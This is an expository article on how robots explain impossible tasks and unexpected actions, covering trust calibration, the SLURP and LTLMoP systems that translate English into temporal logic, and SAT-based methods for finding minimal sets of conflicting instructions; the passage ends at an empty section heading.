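# How robots explain tasks they cannot do and actions people did not expect, and how those explanations are tested

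## What a robot has to explain, and to whom

Robot explanation is a branch of robotics that studies how robots can tell people, in ordinary language, why they cannot do what someone has asked or why they have just done something. It took shape from about 2011, when several groups in the United States began adding language to robots that made decisions using logic or mathematical planning. It draws on linguistics and on the psychology of how people use automatic equipment, and much of the later work has been experiments on whether the explanations help people.

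A robot may have to explain why it cannot do a task or why it acted as it did. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that does the first. When a user tells a robot "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Visit the kitchen", the system replies that it cannot achieve the goal of visiting the kitchen, then lists the two conflicting instructions. *Explaining robot actions* (Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012), a two-page paper from Lockheed Martin's research laboratories, gives an example of the second. Someone asks a robot, "Why did you turn left there?", and the robot answers, "I detected a person at the end of the hallway."

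The kitchen request is an unachievable task, meaning that nothing the robot can do would fulfil it, given its instructions, abilities and surroundings. The left turn is an unexpected action, meaning that the robot had a reason for it but the person watching did not predict or understand it. According to *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), an autonomous assistant should at least be able to explain why it chose a plan and why it considers some objectives unachievable.

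When a robot cannot do a task, it has no action to account for, so it has to explain what prevents the task. In the kitchen case, two instructions conflict, and the user can resolve the conflict by withdrawing either one. Sometimes the robot lacks an ability. Lignos and colleagues tested their system in a simulated search-and-rescue game where freeing hostages was the human player's job, but some players told the robot to do it. The researchers thought the robot's reply should have shown that it understood the request but could not perform it. The software could not give that reply because it mistook "rescue" for a noun. The robot's surroundings can also make a task impossible. *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2012) gives the example of a robot told to patrol every region of a workspace whose regions are not all connected. Other requests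 become impossible only if certain events occur. For example, a robot can obey both "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" until the person walks into the kitchen.

To explain an unexpected action, a robot should give the goal, belief or observation behind it. The person in the hallway was an observation. A belief, in the sense roboticists use, is the robot's estimate of something it cannot sense directly. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), for example, a robot estimates a 33% chance that a shop contains toxic chemicals. To illustrate a goal, Lignos and colleagues imagine a robot that has been told to go to the kitchen and stay out of the dining room. It takes the long way round, through the study, and when someone asks what it is doing, it says it is trying to "visit kitchen". That is true and may be enough, but a person puzzled by the detour would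 still want to know that the robot had been told to avoid the dining room.

In both cases an explanation gives a cause, which error codes, apologies and descriptions of what happened do not. An error code indicates only that something failed. Raman and Kress-Gazit complained that when no program could meet the user's instructions, the robot-programming tools of their day typically did not identify the source of the failure, and finding it became "an unstructured and time-consuming process". An apology acknowledges the failure and may placate the user. In an imagined scene in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023), a robot runs into trouble and says, "My bad, it is too close to you". "My bad" is the apology, and the rest is the explanation. A description such as "I turned left at the junction" is accurate but only repeats what the person has already seen.

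The right cause to mention also depends on who is asking. In *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) distinguish three groups: robotics specialists, domain experts and non-expert users. Domain experts, such as rescue crews, train with a robot before using it, which gives them a workable mental model of what it can do and why it acts as it does. Non-expert users, who may first meet a robot in a library or a shopping mall, have no such model or have one from films. Papagni and Koeszegi conclude that a robot should begin by saying what it is for and what it can and cannot do, before anything unexpected happens, because people who don't know what a robot should do cannot notice when it does something else.

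In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) had non-expert users in mind and used a hospital assistant as their example. Professionals have the problem too. *Explanation Capabilities for Behavior-Based Robot Control*, a NASA technical brief (Huntsberger, 2012), reports on a study of people working remotely with an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle's behaviour did not match the operators' mental models, and errors increased as the vehicle became more autonomous. The study concluded, among other things, that such vehicles need a way to describe what action they choose and why.

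### Trust, and when to withhold it

Most of this work eventually appeals to trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later robot researchers draw on heavily, defines trust as a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This expectation is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it.

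People can rely on a machine too much or too little, errors usually called misuse and disuse after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). With a robot, misuse means acting on what it says when it is wrong, and disuse means ignoring it when it is right. A household smoke alarm can lead to both. If it goes off whenever someone makes toast, the family may eventually disuse it by taking the battery out. If the sensor has failed without anyone noticing, they misuse the alarm by continuing to rely on it.

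Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many of those to designers overlooking how rare the danger is. If a home fire alarm goes off wrongly one day in a hundred and the house has a real fire once in thirty years, the family will hear about 110 false alarms for every true one, even if the alarm never misses a fire. They might understandably ignore it. Lee and See give more serious examples. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

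Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a robot and how reliable the robot is, ideally case by case. Lee and See use "calibration" for the attitude alone. In overtrust, a person's trust exceeds what the machine can do, and in distrust it falls short. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, treats the absence of misuse and disuse as the sign that trust is well calibrated, but Lee and See say that other factors also affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that people under time pressure may also over-rely on a robot without properly assessing what it can do. People's answers to a trust questionnaire can therefore differ from their behavior, so an experimenter needs to measure both.

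Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, distinguish global trust, in the robot overall, from local trust, in a particular function or setting. Their factory robot might say, "I correctly place items I move 90% of the time." That helps someone decide whether to employ the robot, but it doesn't tell a co-worker which items to check. Their example for local trust is a partly self-driving car that has trained mostly on highways and does worse on city streets. The hope is that explanations can give people this more specific information when they have to make a decision. For example, if a smoke alarm could report that steam from the shower had set it off, the family could ignore that alarm and still run from the next one.

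So more trust is not always better. If a robot's camera is faulty, an explanation that makes people trust the robot more in every situation will lead some of them into danger. Wang and colleagues say the goal is for people to know when to trust a robot and when not to, and Sanneman and Shah make the same point in criticizing much of the field. Their criticism applies to Lomas and colleagues, whose 2012 abstract opens with the aim of increasing "human trust in robots", without limiting that aim to robots that deserve it.

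### From expert systems to robots

The idea that a machine should explain itself is older than these robots. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, applied many if-then rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections. When it prompted for information, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that made the question relevant, and type it again to follow the chain of reasoning up towards the program's main goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a program should be able to explain its actions so that both experts and non-experts would accept it more readily.

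For years, the idea that explanations affect users' confidence was largely an assumption. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, still found "little empirical evidence" for it. They had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of an expert system with different kinds of explanation. The explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification, which gives a reason for accepting the conclusion, changed attitudes most. This shows that explanations can persuade, but it is hard to say whether the auditors were right to be persuaded, because nobody can readily verify whether an auditing decision was correct. Ye and Johnson expected the finding to carry over to other fields with the same problem.

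Explaining is harder for a robot than for an expert system such as MYCIN. MYCIN reasoned in rules that a specialist could read, so it could answer a question by showing the rule. *A Robotic World Model Framework Designed to Facilitate Human-robot Communication* (Lomas, Cross and colleagues, 2011) describes a "language barrier" between people, who think of the world as objects in space, and robots, which typically store it as coordinates of free and occupied space. A list of waypoints would not help a firefighter who asks the way to the extinguisher. Someone has to build a translation from the robot's terms into the listener's, and the translated explanation may not match what the robot computed.

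Three lines of work addressed these problems. Between 2011 and 2015, Raman, Kress-Gazit, Lignos and their colleagues studied tasks that a robot could not do. Lomas's group worked on questions about a robot's actions from 2011. From 2015, Wang and Pynadath built simulated missions to test whether explanations led people to trust a robot at the right moments. The problem of impossible requests has since returned in a new form. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) point out in *SafeTap* that large language models increasingly turn people's requests into robot actions, with no guarantee that the resulting commands stay within physical limits.

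### Faithful and useful

Two standards apply to all these systems. The first is that an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it states what actually determined the robot's behaviour. No explanation includes every cause, and a faithful one may leave out many, as long as it does not replace the real causes with others.

Papagni and Koeszegi instead count an explanation as successful when the robot and the listener agree that it is plausible in the circumstances. They argue that explanations are always incomplete approximations, and that people making sense of an event look for a plausible story more than an exact one. They seem right that explanations are incomplete, but their conclusion is riskier, especially for the non-expert listeners they most want to protect, who cannot check what the robot tells them. Suppose a robot turned left because its map still showed a crate that someone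 had moved the day before, but it said it turned because of the person at the end of the hallway. The listener would find that plausible, but would wrongly predict what the robot would do the next time the hallway was empty, and nobody would correct the map.

Papagni and Koeszegi are more convincing when they insist that people must be able to understand an explanation. A printout of every coordinate the planner consulted would be faithful, but it wouldn't help someone who meets the robot in a corridor. The second standard is therefore that an explanation should help the listener decide what to do, such as withdraw an instruction, put on protective gear or call a technician. What helps depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues observe that a robot's stated confidence may be enough for a teammate deciding whether to believe a warning, while a person who has to repair the robot needs to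 know that the camera is at fault.

A reply can help people reword a command and still mislead them about what the robot can do. When players in the rescue game used the verb "walk", the robot answered, "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk". They tried "go" or "move" instead, and that worked. The robot could move, but it had no entry connecting the word "walk" to its movement action. A player who took the reply literally would have concluded that the robot could not travel at all.

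## Turning a spoken command into rules that can be checked

Before a robot can explain why a task is impossible, its software has to work out that the task is impossible. To do that, it must translate the English command into precise rules that a program can check against one another and against a map. Raman and colleagues built one of the first systems to turn a non-expert's English into such rules and produce explanations from them. Lignos and colleagues extended it with a fuller translation into logic and a user study.

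The system combines SLURP (the Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform), which translates English into logic, with LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), an older toolkit that tries to build a controller from that logic. The controller is the program that chooses the robot's next move at every step. LTLMoP already accepted "structured English", a fixed set of sentence patterns such as "If you are activating seeking then visit all rooms", but users had to understand much of the underlying logic to write sentences that worked. SLURP was meant to let them write as they would to another person. Users typed their commands rather than speaking them. On the physical robot, they used a tablet app that resembled a messaging program, according to *SUBTLE* (Marcus, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2016), the final report of the US Army project behind the system.

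### Always, eventually and next

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about what is always true, eventually true or true at the next step. It treats time as an endless series of steps, and at each step a basic statement, or proposition, is either true or false. For example, "hallway" is true when the robot is in the hallway, "camera" when its camera is on, and "intruder" when its sensors detect an intruder. The robot controls the first two propositions, while the third depends on its surroundings.

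Ordinary logical symbols connect the propositions: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ⇒ for "if … then" and ⇔ for "exactly when". LTL adds ○ for "next", ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always".

| Formula | English reading |
|---|---|
| ○ hallway | The robot is in the hallway at the next step. |
| ◇ hallway | The robot is in the hallway at some step, now or later. |
| □ ¬hallway | The robot is never in the hallway. |
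| □◇ hallway | However long the robot has been running, it will be in the hallway again. |
| □(○ intruder ⇒ ○ camera) | Whenever an intruder is about to appear, the camera is on at that same step. |

A single visit satisfies "eventually". "Always eventually" is never finished, which makes it the right formula for a patrol.

A specification is all the rules and goals that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. LTLMoP requires it to have the form "environment assumptions ⇒ robot requirements", which *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) had used to build controllers automatically. Each side consists of starting conditions, safety rules and goals. A starting condition describes only the first step. A safety rule begins with "always" and limits what may happen from one step to the next. A goal has the form "always eventually".

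Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate this in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* with a robot that plays hide-and-seek in a house. The user assumes two things about the environment. None of the robot's sensors is active at the start, and the robot never hears the "ready" whistle at the same moment as it finds the other player. The robot itself starts on the porch, counting. It must never hide and count at the same time, and while it is seeking it must keep visiting every room. The example has no environment goals, but a user might assume that a closed door always eventually opens again.

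LTLMoP also generates safety rules automatically from the map. In the hide-and-seek house, for example, a robot on the porch can only stay there or move to the living room or kitchen at the next step. Without these rules, a controller could satisfy the rest of the task's rules by moving the robot through walls.

The "if … then" form of the specification limits what the controller guarantees. An if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so if the surroundings break one of the assumptions, the robot satisfies the specification whatever it does. For example, if the user has assumed that the other player never hides in the kitchen, but the player does, the guarantee no longer covers the robot's behaviour. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and a fully known map. When such a system reports that a task is impossible, the result holds only for the robot's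 map and the user's assumptions.

The fixed form also cannot express some requirements, such as ◇□, "at some point this becomes true and stays true for ever". Kress-Gazit and colleagues accepted the restriction because it makes building a controller computationally manageable, and they reported that they could express or translate most of the tasks they had met. But some of those translations are roundabout, including the one for "Go to the hallway".

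### "Go to the hallway"

SLURP first analyzes the command's grammar, using a program called a tagger to label each word with its part of speech, such as "go" as a verb and "hallway" as a noun. A parser then arranges the words into a tree, in which "to the hallway" is attached to "go". Both tools are general-purpose, so a developer who moves the system from a hospital to a search and rescue mission doesn't need to write a new grammar, only add the new kinds of command.

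English commands leave "you" unspoken, so the parsed sentence has no subject. Most language software of the time ignored the missing subject. SLURP restores it as an empty placeholder, which gives "Go to the hallway" the same underlying structure as a statement such as "A patient is in room 1". The next stage can then handle commands and statements in the same way.

That stage works out who is to do what, using VerbNet, a large database of English verbs. VerbNet groups verbs that have similar meanings in similar contexts, such as "carry", "lug" and "haul", and gives the lists of roles, called frames, that can accompany each group. For "Go to the hallway", the frame has an agent (the robot, which is the unspoken subject), the verb "go", the preposition "to" and a location, the hallway. If several frames fit a sentence, SLURP uses the one that accounts for the most roles, so it keeps the kitchen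 in "Carry meals from the kitchen".

The last stage generates the formulas. The natural translation would be ◇ hallway, but LTLMoP accepts only goals of the form "always eventually", and □◇ hallway would send the robot back to the hallway for ever. SLURP therefore adds a proposition that stands for the robot's memory of having been there. With "memory" as its short name, the three formulas are:

- ¬memory. At the start, the robot has not visited the hallway.
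- □(○ memory ⇔ (memory ∨ ○ hallway)). At every step, the robot will have the memory next exactly when it has it already or is about to be in the hallway.
- □◇ memory. The robot always eventually has the memory.

Suppose the robot starts in the lounge, enters the hallway at the second step and leaves at the third. The memory starts false, becomes true, and then stays true because of the second formula. One visit therefore satisfies the goal permanently, and the robot can then do something else. Lignos and colleagues concede that the translation is "arguably unintuitive" and attribute this to the restricted form.

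"Don't go to the hallway" becomes the single safety rule □ ¬hallway. Negating "Go to the hallway" would give the same rule if that command had been translated as ◇ hallway, since "not eventually" means "never", but negating the memory formulas does not. Negating all three together requires only that at least one of them fail, so a robot could comply by entering the hallway and not recording the visit. Negating the goal alone gives "from some point on, never have the memory", which is the ◇□ pattern that the restricted form excludes. Lignos and colleagues considered a similar goal, always eventually lacking the memory. It would keep the robot out, because the memory never lapses, but it is a clumsy way to express a ban. They instead made every negative command a safety rule.

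Negation in conditional commands needs similar care. "If you see an intruder, activate your camera" becomes □(○ intruder ⇒ ○ camera). If the command instead ends with "do not activate your camera", SLURP changes the last part to ○ ¬camera. Putting "not" in front of the whole formula would require an intruder to appear at some point while the camera was off, which the robot cannot bring about. Such mistakes matter for explanation because a mistranslated "don't" can create a conflict that was not in the user's instructions, or hide a real one.

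### The generation tree

While SLURP translates a command, it keeps a record called a generation tree, which links each formula to the sentence, or part of a sentence, that produced it. For "Go to the lounge", the tree has the user's sentence at the top and the formulas at the bottom:

- "Go to the lounge."
  - Command: go. Location: lounge.
    - Initially, "lounge" has not been visited.
      - ¬memory
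    - Visit "lounge".
      - □(○ memory ⇔ (memory ∨ ○ lounge))
      - □◇ memory

LTLMoP needs this record to explain problems to the user because it finds them in the formulas rather than in the English. When instructions conflict, its analysis returns a minimal core, a small group of formulas that cannot all hold. One of them may well be the rule for updating the memory, which would mean nothing to a hospital visitor. The software can follow the tree upwards from that formula to "Visit 'lounge'" and then to the user's own sentence. The intermediate wording is useful when one sentence produces many formulas. For "Go to all patient rooms", SLURP makes a separate branch for each room, so an explanation can identify the one room that causes the problem. The movement rules cannot be traced to a user's sentence because they come from the map.

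SLURP builds the tree as it translates, so an explanation drawn from the tree is faithful to how each formula arose. But if SLURP has misread a command, the explanation will trace a formula the user never intended back to a sentence that seems to have nothing wrong with it. The physical robot partly guarded against this by restating each command in its own words before acting. When a commander told it to fetch a bomb defuser and "come back here", it replied that it would retrieve the defuser and go to the hall. Marcus and colleagues point out that this gave the commander a chance to correct the robot's reading of "here".

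### Fourteen people and a robot called Junior

Lignos and colleagues used the search-and-rescue game mentioned earlier to test how well SLURP coped with untrained users. Each of 14 participants had to search a floor of 14 rooms with a simulated robot, Junior. Junior had to defuse bombs, while the player had to rescue hostages and stop the hostage takers from escaping. A player who walked into a room with a live bomb lost. The researchers did not tell participants which commands worked, but asked them to talk to Junior as they might to a person who needed instructions and to avoid "Tarzan-speak". After four training rounds, all 14 participants completed the full mission.

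The participants gave 628 commands. The researchers excluded 69 of these, or 11%, and analysed the other 559. SLURP understood 526 of them, or 94.1%, and each of those led to a working controller. The 33 errors had these causes:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part of speech | 10 | "Rescue" taken for a noun |
| Verb with no usable entry | 9 | "walk" |
| Shorthand | 7 | "defuse" on its own |
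| Other | 4 | "it" in "If you see a bomb, defuse it" |
| Unrecognised part of the verb's frame | 2 | "around" in "Turn around" |
| Unspoken subject not restored | 1 | "Go to north rooms, then go to east rooms" |

Most of the grammatical mistakes occurred because the tagger and parser were trained mainly on news articles, which contain few commands. Missing verbs were easier to fix. For example, VerbNet had no entry for "defuse", so the researchers added one before the study and linked it to the simulated robot's defusing action.

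The figure of 94.1% depends on what the researchers excluded. They left out typing errors, jokes such as an order to dance, remarks such as "good job", needless repeats of commands that had already failed, and commands that the game software failed to process. They also left out commands that the robot could not perform, such as orders to go to places not on the map. If every excluded command counted as a failure, the rate would be 84%, although that would be harsh because it would penalize the system for jokes. The scoring is a bigger weakness, because a program labelled each command as understood or not from the system's own response. If SLURP misread a command but responded as if it had understood, the command could have counted as a success.

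The study showed that untrained people could get their commands across. It excluded impossible commands, which is reasonable in a test of language understanding, but those are the commands that call for an explanation. It therefore did not test whether explaining why a task was impossible, for example because instructions conflicted, helped anyone.

### Replies to a command the robot did not understand

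The study does offer some evidence about a simpler kind of explanation, the reply SLURP gives when it cannot translate a command. A system that depends on a formal grammar typically reports only that it could not parse the sentence, so the user doesn't know whether to change the verb, the noun or the word order. But SLURP could often report how far it had got. It replied to "If there is a bomb, defuse it" with "Sorry, I don't understand what you mean by 'it'", so the player knows to repeat the noun. Even the misleading reply "I don't know how to walk" identified the word to replace.

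Marcus and colleagues give a transcript from the physical robot that shows the difference within one conversation. The commander typed "Disarm the dynamite". VerbNet had no suitable entry for "disarm", so the robot replied that it had not understood at all, which was no more helpful than a parsing failure. When the commander tried "Defuse the dynamite", the robot replied, "Sorry, I don't know anything about dynamite." This made it clear that the noun was the problem, and "Defuse the bombs" worked.

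Lignos and colleagues credit such replies with helping players find wording that worked. This is plausible, but no comparison group received only "parsing failed", so we don't know how much the more specific replies helped. Players might have tried "go" after "walk" without them.

### Newer translators

Penn Natural Language Processing, which hosts SLURP's code, last updated it in January 2014, and builders now have much better translators. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) place SLURP in the first of three generations of translators. The second generation uses neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, and the third uses large language models, now the most common approach. They tested translators on three sets of instructions and counted an answer as correct only if it was logically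 equivalent to the intended formula. This is a stricter standard than the one in the Junior study. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0% on errands for a mobile robot, 74.0% on sentences that translate into complicated nested formulas and 97.2% on commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower on all three. A small translator that Schön and colleagues built to run on the robot itself scored 80.0%, 66.3% and 95.4%.

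The small translator is designed to produce only grammatically valid formulas, but as many as a third were wrong, so the researchers distinguish a valid formula from one that means what the user meant. For the errands and the mine rover, their translator recognises patterns such as "visit" and "avoid" and fills in the places, so a builder could label each part of the formula much as SLURP did. A language model that writes the formula symbol by symbol leaves no generation tree, so a builder would need another way to link the formula to the user's words before the robot could explain a conflict in those words.

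## Finding the smallest set of instructions that conflict

Once SLURP has translated the user's commands into formulas, LTLMoP tries to build a controller from them. Its method is complete, meaning that it finds a controller whenever one exists. If it fails, no controller can guarantee the task, and the specification is called unsynthesizable. The failure does not show which rules conflict, however. A hospital robot may have dozens of rules, of which perhaps only two or three conflict.

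### Four kinds of impossible task

An unsynthesizable specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot meet it whatever the surroundings do, and unrealizable if the robot can meet it in some of the surroundings that the user's assumptions permit but not in all of them. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, illustrate the difference with a patrol of several rooms. The patrol is unsatisfiable if no route connects two of the rooms, and unrealizable if a door connects them but someone may close it. Even if no one ever closes the door, LTLMoP will not build a controller for this patrol, because it builds only controllers that work in all permitted surroundings. Adding the assumption that a closed door eventually reopens would solve the problem, because the robot could wait.

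The robot can also fail in two ways. In deadlock, it reaches a point where every next move breaks a safety rule. In livelock, it always has a legal move but can never reach one of its goals without breaking a rule. Both patrols are examples of livelock, since the robot can keep moving around the rooms on its own side. The table gives an example of each combination from the work of Raman, Kress-Gazit and Lignos.

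| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | A hospital robot starts in a hall and must always have its camera on. It may not use the camera in that hall or in any room it is allowed to enter next. | The instructions are "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Visit the kitchen". The robot can stay in the hallway for ever, but it never makes the visit. |
| Unrealizable | A robot is in region r5 of a corridor. If it senses a person, it must not be in r5, but it must also stay where it is. When someone appears, it has no legal move. | A robot must reach the far end of the corridor but keep out of r5, halfway along, while it senses a person. If it always senses one, it can only move around at the near end. |

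### Coarse feedback, 2011 to 2013

LTLMoP's first analysis of such failures identified the kind of failure but not the exact rules behind it. *Analyzing Unsynthesizable High-Level Robot Specifications in LTLMoP* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2011) demonstrated it on a fire-fighting robot that patrols a house. Whenever the robot senses a person, it must radio for help and stay where it is. It must also carry hazardous items to the porch and keep off the porch when it is not carrying one. If someone appears while the robot is on the porch empty-handed, it has to both stay and leave. This is an unrealizable deadlock, and LTLMoP reported, "System is unrealizable because the environment can force a safety violation".

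Raman and Kress-Gazit published the full procedure in 2012. To detect deadlock, the program works backwards from the situations in which the robot has no legal move. It adds every situation from which the surroundings can force the robot into one already in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to add. If the final set includes the robot's starting situation, deadlock is possible. To find the goal responsible for a livelock, the program removes all the goals and adds them back one at a time, trying to build a controller after each. It reports the first goal for which this fails.

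In the 2013 journal version, Raman and Kress-Gazit stated that the analysis was complete, meaning that every impossible robot specification fell into one of its categories. The feedback was still coarse, however. For a deadlock, LTLMoP highlighted all the starting conditions and all the safety rules. For the corridor task, it would correctly highlight the goal, but also every safety rule, including an irrelevant order to keep the camera on. A user can easily find the sentence at fault in a specification of four sentences, but the highlighting would be little help in one of forty.

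### What counts as a minimal core

A minimal core is a set of requirements that the robot cannot meet together, but can meet once any one of them is removed. To put this formally, let E be the user's assumptions about the environment and R the set of requirements on the robot. The specification is E ⇒ R. A subset C of R is a minimal core if:

- E ⇒ C is unsynthesizable, and
- E ⇒ C′ is synthesizable for every C′ that contains some but not all of the requirements in C.

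Removing a requirement never makes a task harder, because a controller that meets a list of requirements also meets any shorter list taken from it. To check that a conflicting set is minimal, a program therefore only has to try removing each requirement on its own.

The hospital robot in the table shows how every member of a core can be necessary. Lignos and colleagues gave it four instructions: start in the central hall, always activate your camera, don't activate your camera in any restricted area, and avoid the lounge. The halls are restricted areas. The conflict depends on the fourth instruction, though it may look unrelated, because the lounge is unrestricted and opens off the central hall. Without that instruction, the robot could step into the lounge and turn on its camera. The conflict also depends on the starting position, because if the robot could start in the closet, which is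 also unrestricted, it could stay there with the camera on.

A specification can contain minimal cores of different sizes, and the smallest is called a minimum core. Suppose someone also gives this robot the two kitchen instructions. The pair about the kitchen and the four about the camera are both minimal cores, because removing any requirement from either set would end the conflict within it, but only the pair is a minimum core. Raman and Kress-Gazit looked for minimal cores because existing software could find them, and they knew of no practical way to find minimum ones.

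Cores can also overlap. If the instructions are "Visit the kitchen", "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Avoid every room with a stove", then "Visit the kitchen" forms one core with the first ban and another with the second. A user who sees only one core may withdraw "Don't go to the kitchen" and then get a second refusal. Multiple cores are common, at least in engineers' specifications. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) found that most specifications in LTLMoP's restricted form of logic had several cores, and presented faster methods for finding one core or all of them. A repair that weakens requirements must weaken at least one in every core to succeed. Withdrawing "Visit the kitchen" would resolve both conflicts.

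### Unrolling the rules over time

The earliest of the three procedures for finding cores turns the rules into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains one or more conditions on the variables, at least one of which must hold. A SAT solver looks for values that satisfy every clause. If there are none, some solvers can return a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied. LTLMoP uses an off-the-shelf solver called PicoSAT.

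SAT has no built-in way to represent time, so LTLMoP first "unrolls" the specification by replacing each proposition with a separate variable for each time step and copying each safety rule for each step. It also records which rule produced each clause. For a livelock, it adds a clause requiring the robot to have reached its goal at the last step.

For example, take "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". As with "Go to the hallway", SLURP translates the visit using a memory. Let k mean that the robot is in the kitchen, m that it has the memory of having been there, and c that its camera is on. The subscript 0 marks the start, and 1 and 2 mark the two steps after it. Leaving out the map, which this conflict does not need, the clauses are:

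- Kitchen not yet visited: ¬m₀
- Don't go to the kitchen: ¬k₀; ¬k₁; ¬k₂
- Memory rule at step 1: (¬m₁ ∨ m₀ ∨ k₁); (m₁ ∨ ¬m₀); (m₁ ∨ ¬k₁)
- Memory rule at step 2: (¬m₂ ∨ m₁ ∨ k₂); (m₂ ∨ ¬m₁); (m₂ ∨ ¬k₂)
- Always activate your camera: c₁; c₂
- Goal at the last step: m₂

The clause (¬m₁ ∨ m₀ ∨ k₁) means that if the robot has the memory at step 1, it either had the memory at step 0 or is in the kitchen at step 1. The other two clauses for step 1 require the robot to have the memory at that step in either case.

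The contradiction follows by working back from the goal:

1. The goal requires m₂ to be true.
2. By (¬m₂ ∨ m₁ ∨ k₂), either m₁ or k₂ must then be true. The ban makes k₂ false, so m₁ is true.
3. By (¬m₁ ∨ m₀ ∨ k₁), either m₀ or k₁ must be true. The ban makes k₁ false, so m₀ is true.
4. But the starting condition makes m₀ false.

This argument uses six of the thirteen clauses, and removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Neither camera clause is among the six, so the camera instruction is not part of the core. The two core clauses that rule out k₁ and k₂ come from "Don't go to the kitchen", and the other four come from "Visit the kitchen". The program can trace the clauses back to those two sentences using the generation tree.

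The contradiction depends on the starting condition, which Lignos and colleagues omit from the core they print for this example. If m₀ could be true, the robot could start with a memory of a visit it had never made and satisfy everything else by staying out of the kitchen.

These clauses show only that the robot cannot have visited the kitchen by step 2. A longer unrolling would just extend the same chain here, but in other tasks the number of steps matters. For a deadlock, a contradiction must eventually appear, so the program can keep adding steps until it does. A livelock has no such stopping point, so Raman and Kress-Gazit generally used a fixed 15 steps.

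If the unrolling is too short, the result is misleading. Suppose the kitchen were ten rooms away. The robot could not get there in two steps even without the ban, so the solver could return a core made up of the map's rules, and the user would wrongly conclude that the kitchen was unreachable. The unrolling never needs more steps than the number of different states the robot and its sensors can be in, but the number of states doubles with every proposition. Raman and Kress-Gazit left finding the shortest sufficient unrolling to future work.

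The advantage of SAT is speed. On a 1.3 GHz processor, most calls to the solver took less than a millisecond, although calls for one altered specification took about a minute each. Raman and colleagues were using SAT in their hospital system by June 2013, but they could list the conflicting instructions only for unsatisfiable tasks.

### Fixing what the surroundings do

Unrolling alone does not work for unrealizable tasks, because the solver can choose values for the sensors as well as for the robot. In the corridor task, it could make the person sensor false at every step, leaving the way to the goal open. The clauses would then be consistent, so the solver would return no core. One remedy is to unroll the task separately for every possible sequence of sensor readings. With a single sensor and 15 steps, there are 32,768 sequences, and each further step doubles the number.

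A counterstrategy narrows this down. It describes how the robot's surroundings could behave, within the user's assumptions, so that the robot cannot complete its task whatever it does. Raman and Kress-Gazit generated counterstrategies for robots by adapting a method that computer scientists had developed to debug hardware designs. For each situation, the counterstrategy specifies the next sensor readings, the moves still open to the robot and the goal that remains out of reach. In the corridor task, it covers four situations, one each for the robot being in the starting region, r2, r3 and r4. In all four, the sensor detects a person at the next step.

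*Towards minimal explanations of unsynthesizability for high-level robot behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2013) used counterstrategies to fix the sensor values before calling the solver, so the solver could vary only the robot's actions. For a deadlock, checking one step is enough. In the table's example, the robot is in r5 and is about to sense a person. One rule means that it cannot be in r5 at the next step, and the other means that it must stay where it is. The solver returns the two rules, the robot's position and the sensor reading. If the counterstrategy can lead to deadlock in several situations, the program combines their cores, so the result may not be minimal.

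Livelock again requires a choice of how many steps to unroll. Raman and Kress-Gazit report that with eight steps or fewer, the solver's core for the corridor task contains only the map, because the robot could not reach the goal in that time even if it were allowed into r5. With nine or more, the core includes the rule about people. As a rule of thumb, they suggest unrolling for the number of steps between the two most distant situations in the counterstrategy. For this corridor, that is three steps, from the starting region to r4, which is too few for the core to include the rule about people.

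A more serious limit is that the method requires a single sequence of sensor readings that defeats the robot whatever it does, and sometimes the readings have to depend on where the robot goes. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the example of a robot that starts on the deck of a house and has to reach the porch, either through the kitchen or through the bedroom and living room. It must not enter the kitchen when it senses a person or the living room when it senses a fire, and the user assumes that it never senses both at once. The robot can still be kept from the porch if a person appears whenever it is on the deck and a fire whenever it is in the bedroom. But no fixed sequence of readings would do this, because the robot could wait on the deck and enter the kitchen as soon as it sensed a fire, or go through the living room if there was never a fire.

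Raman and Kress-Gazit considered including all the counterstrategy's possible paths in the clauses. They found that the resulting core often contained the constraints they had added to do this instead of the user's rules. For these tasks, they used a slower procedure that does not use SAT.

### Removing one rule at a time

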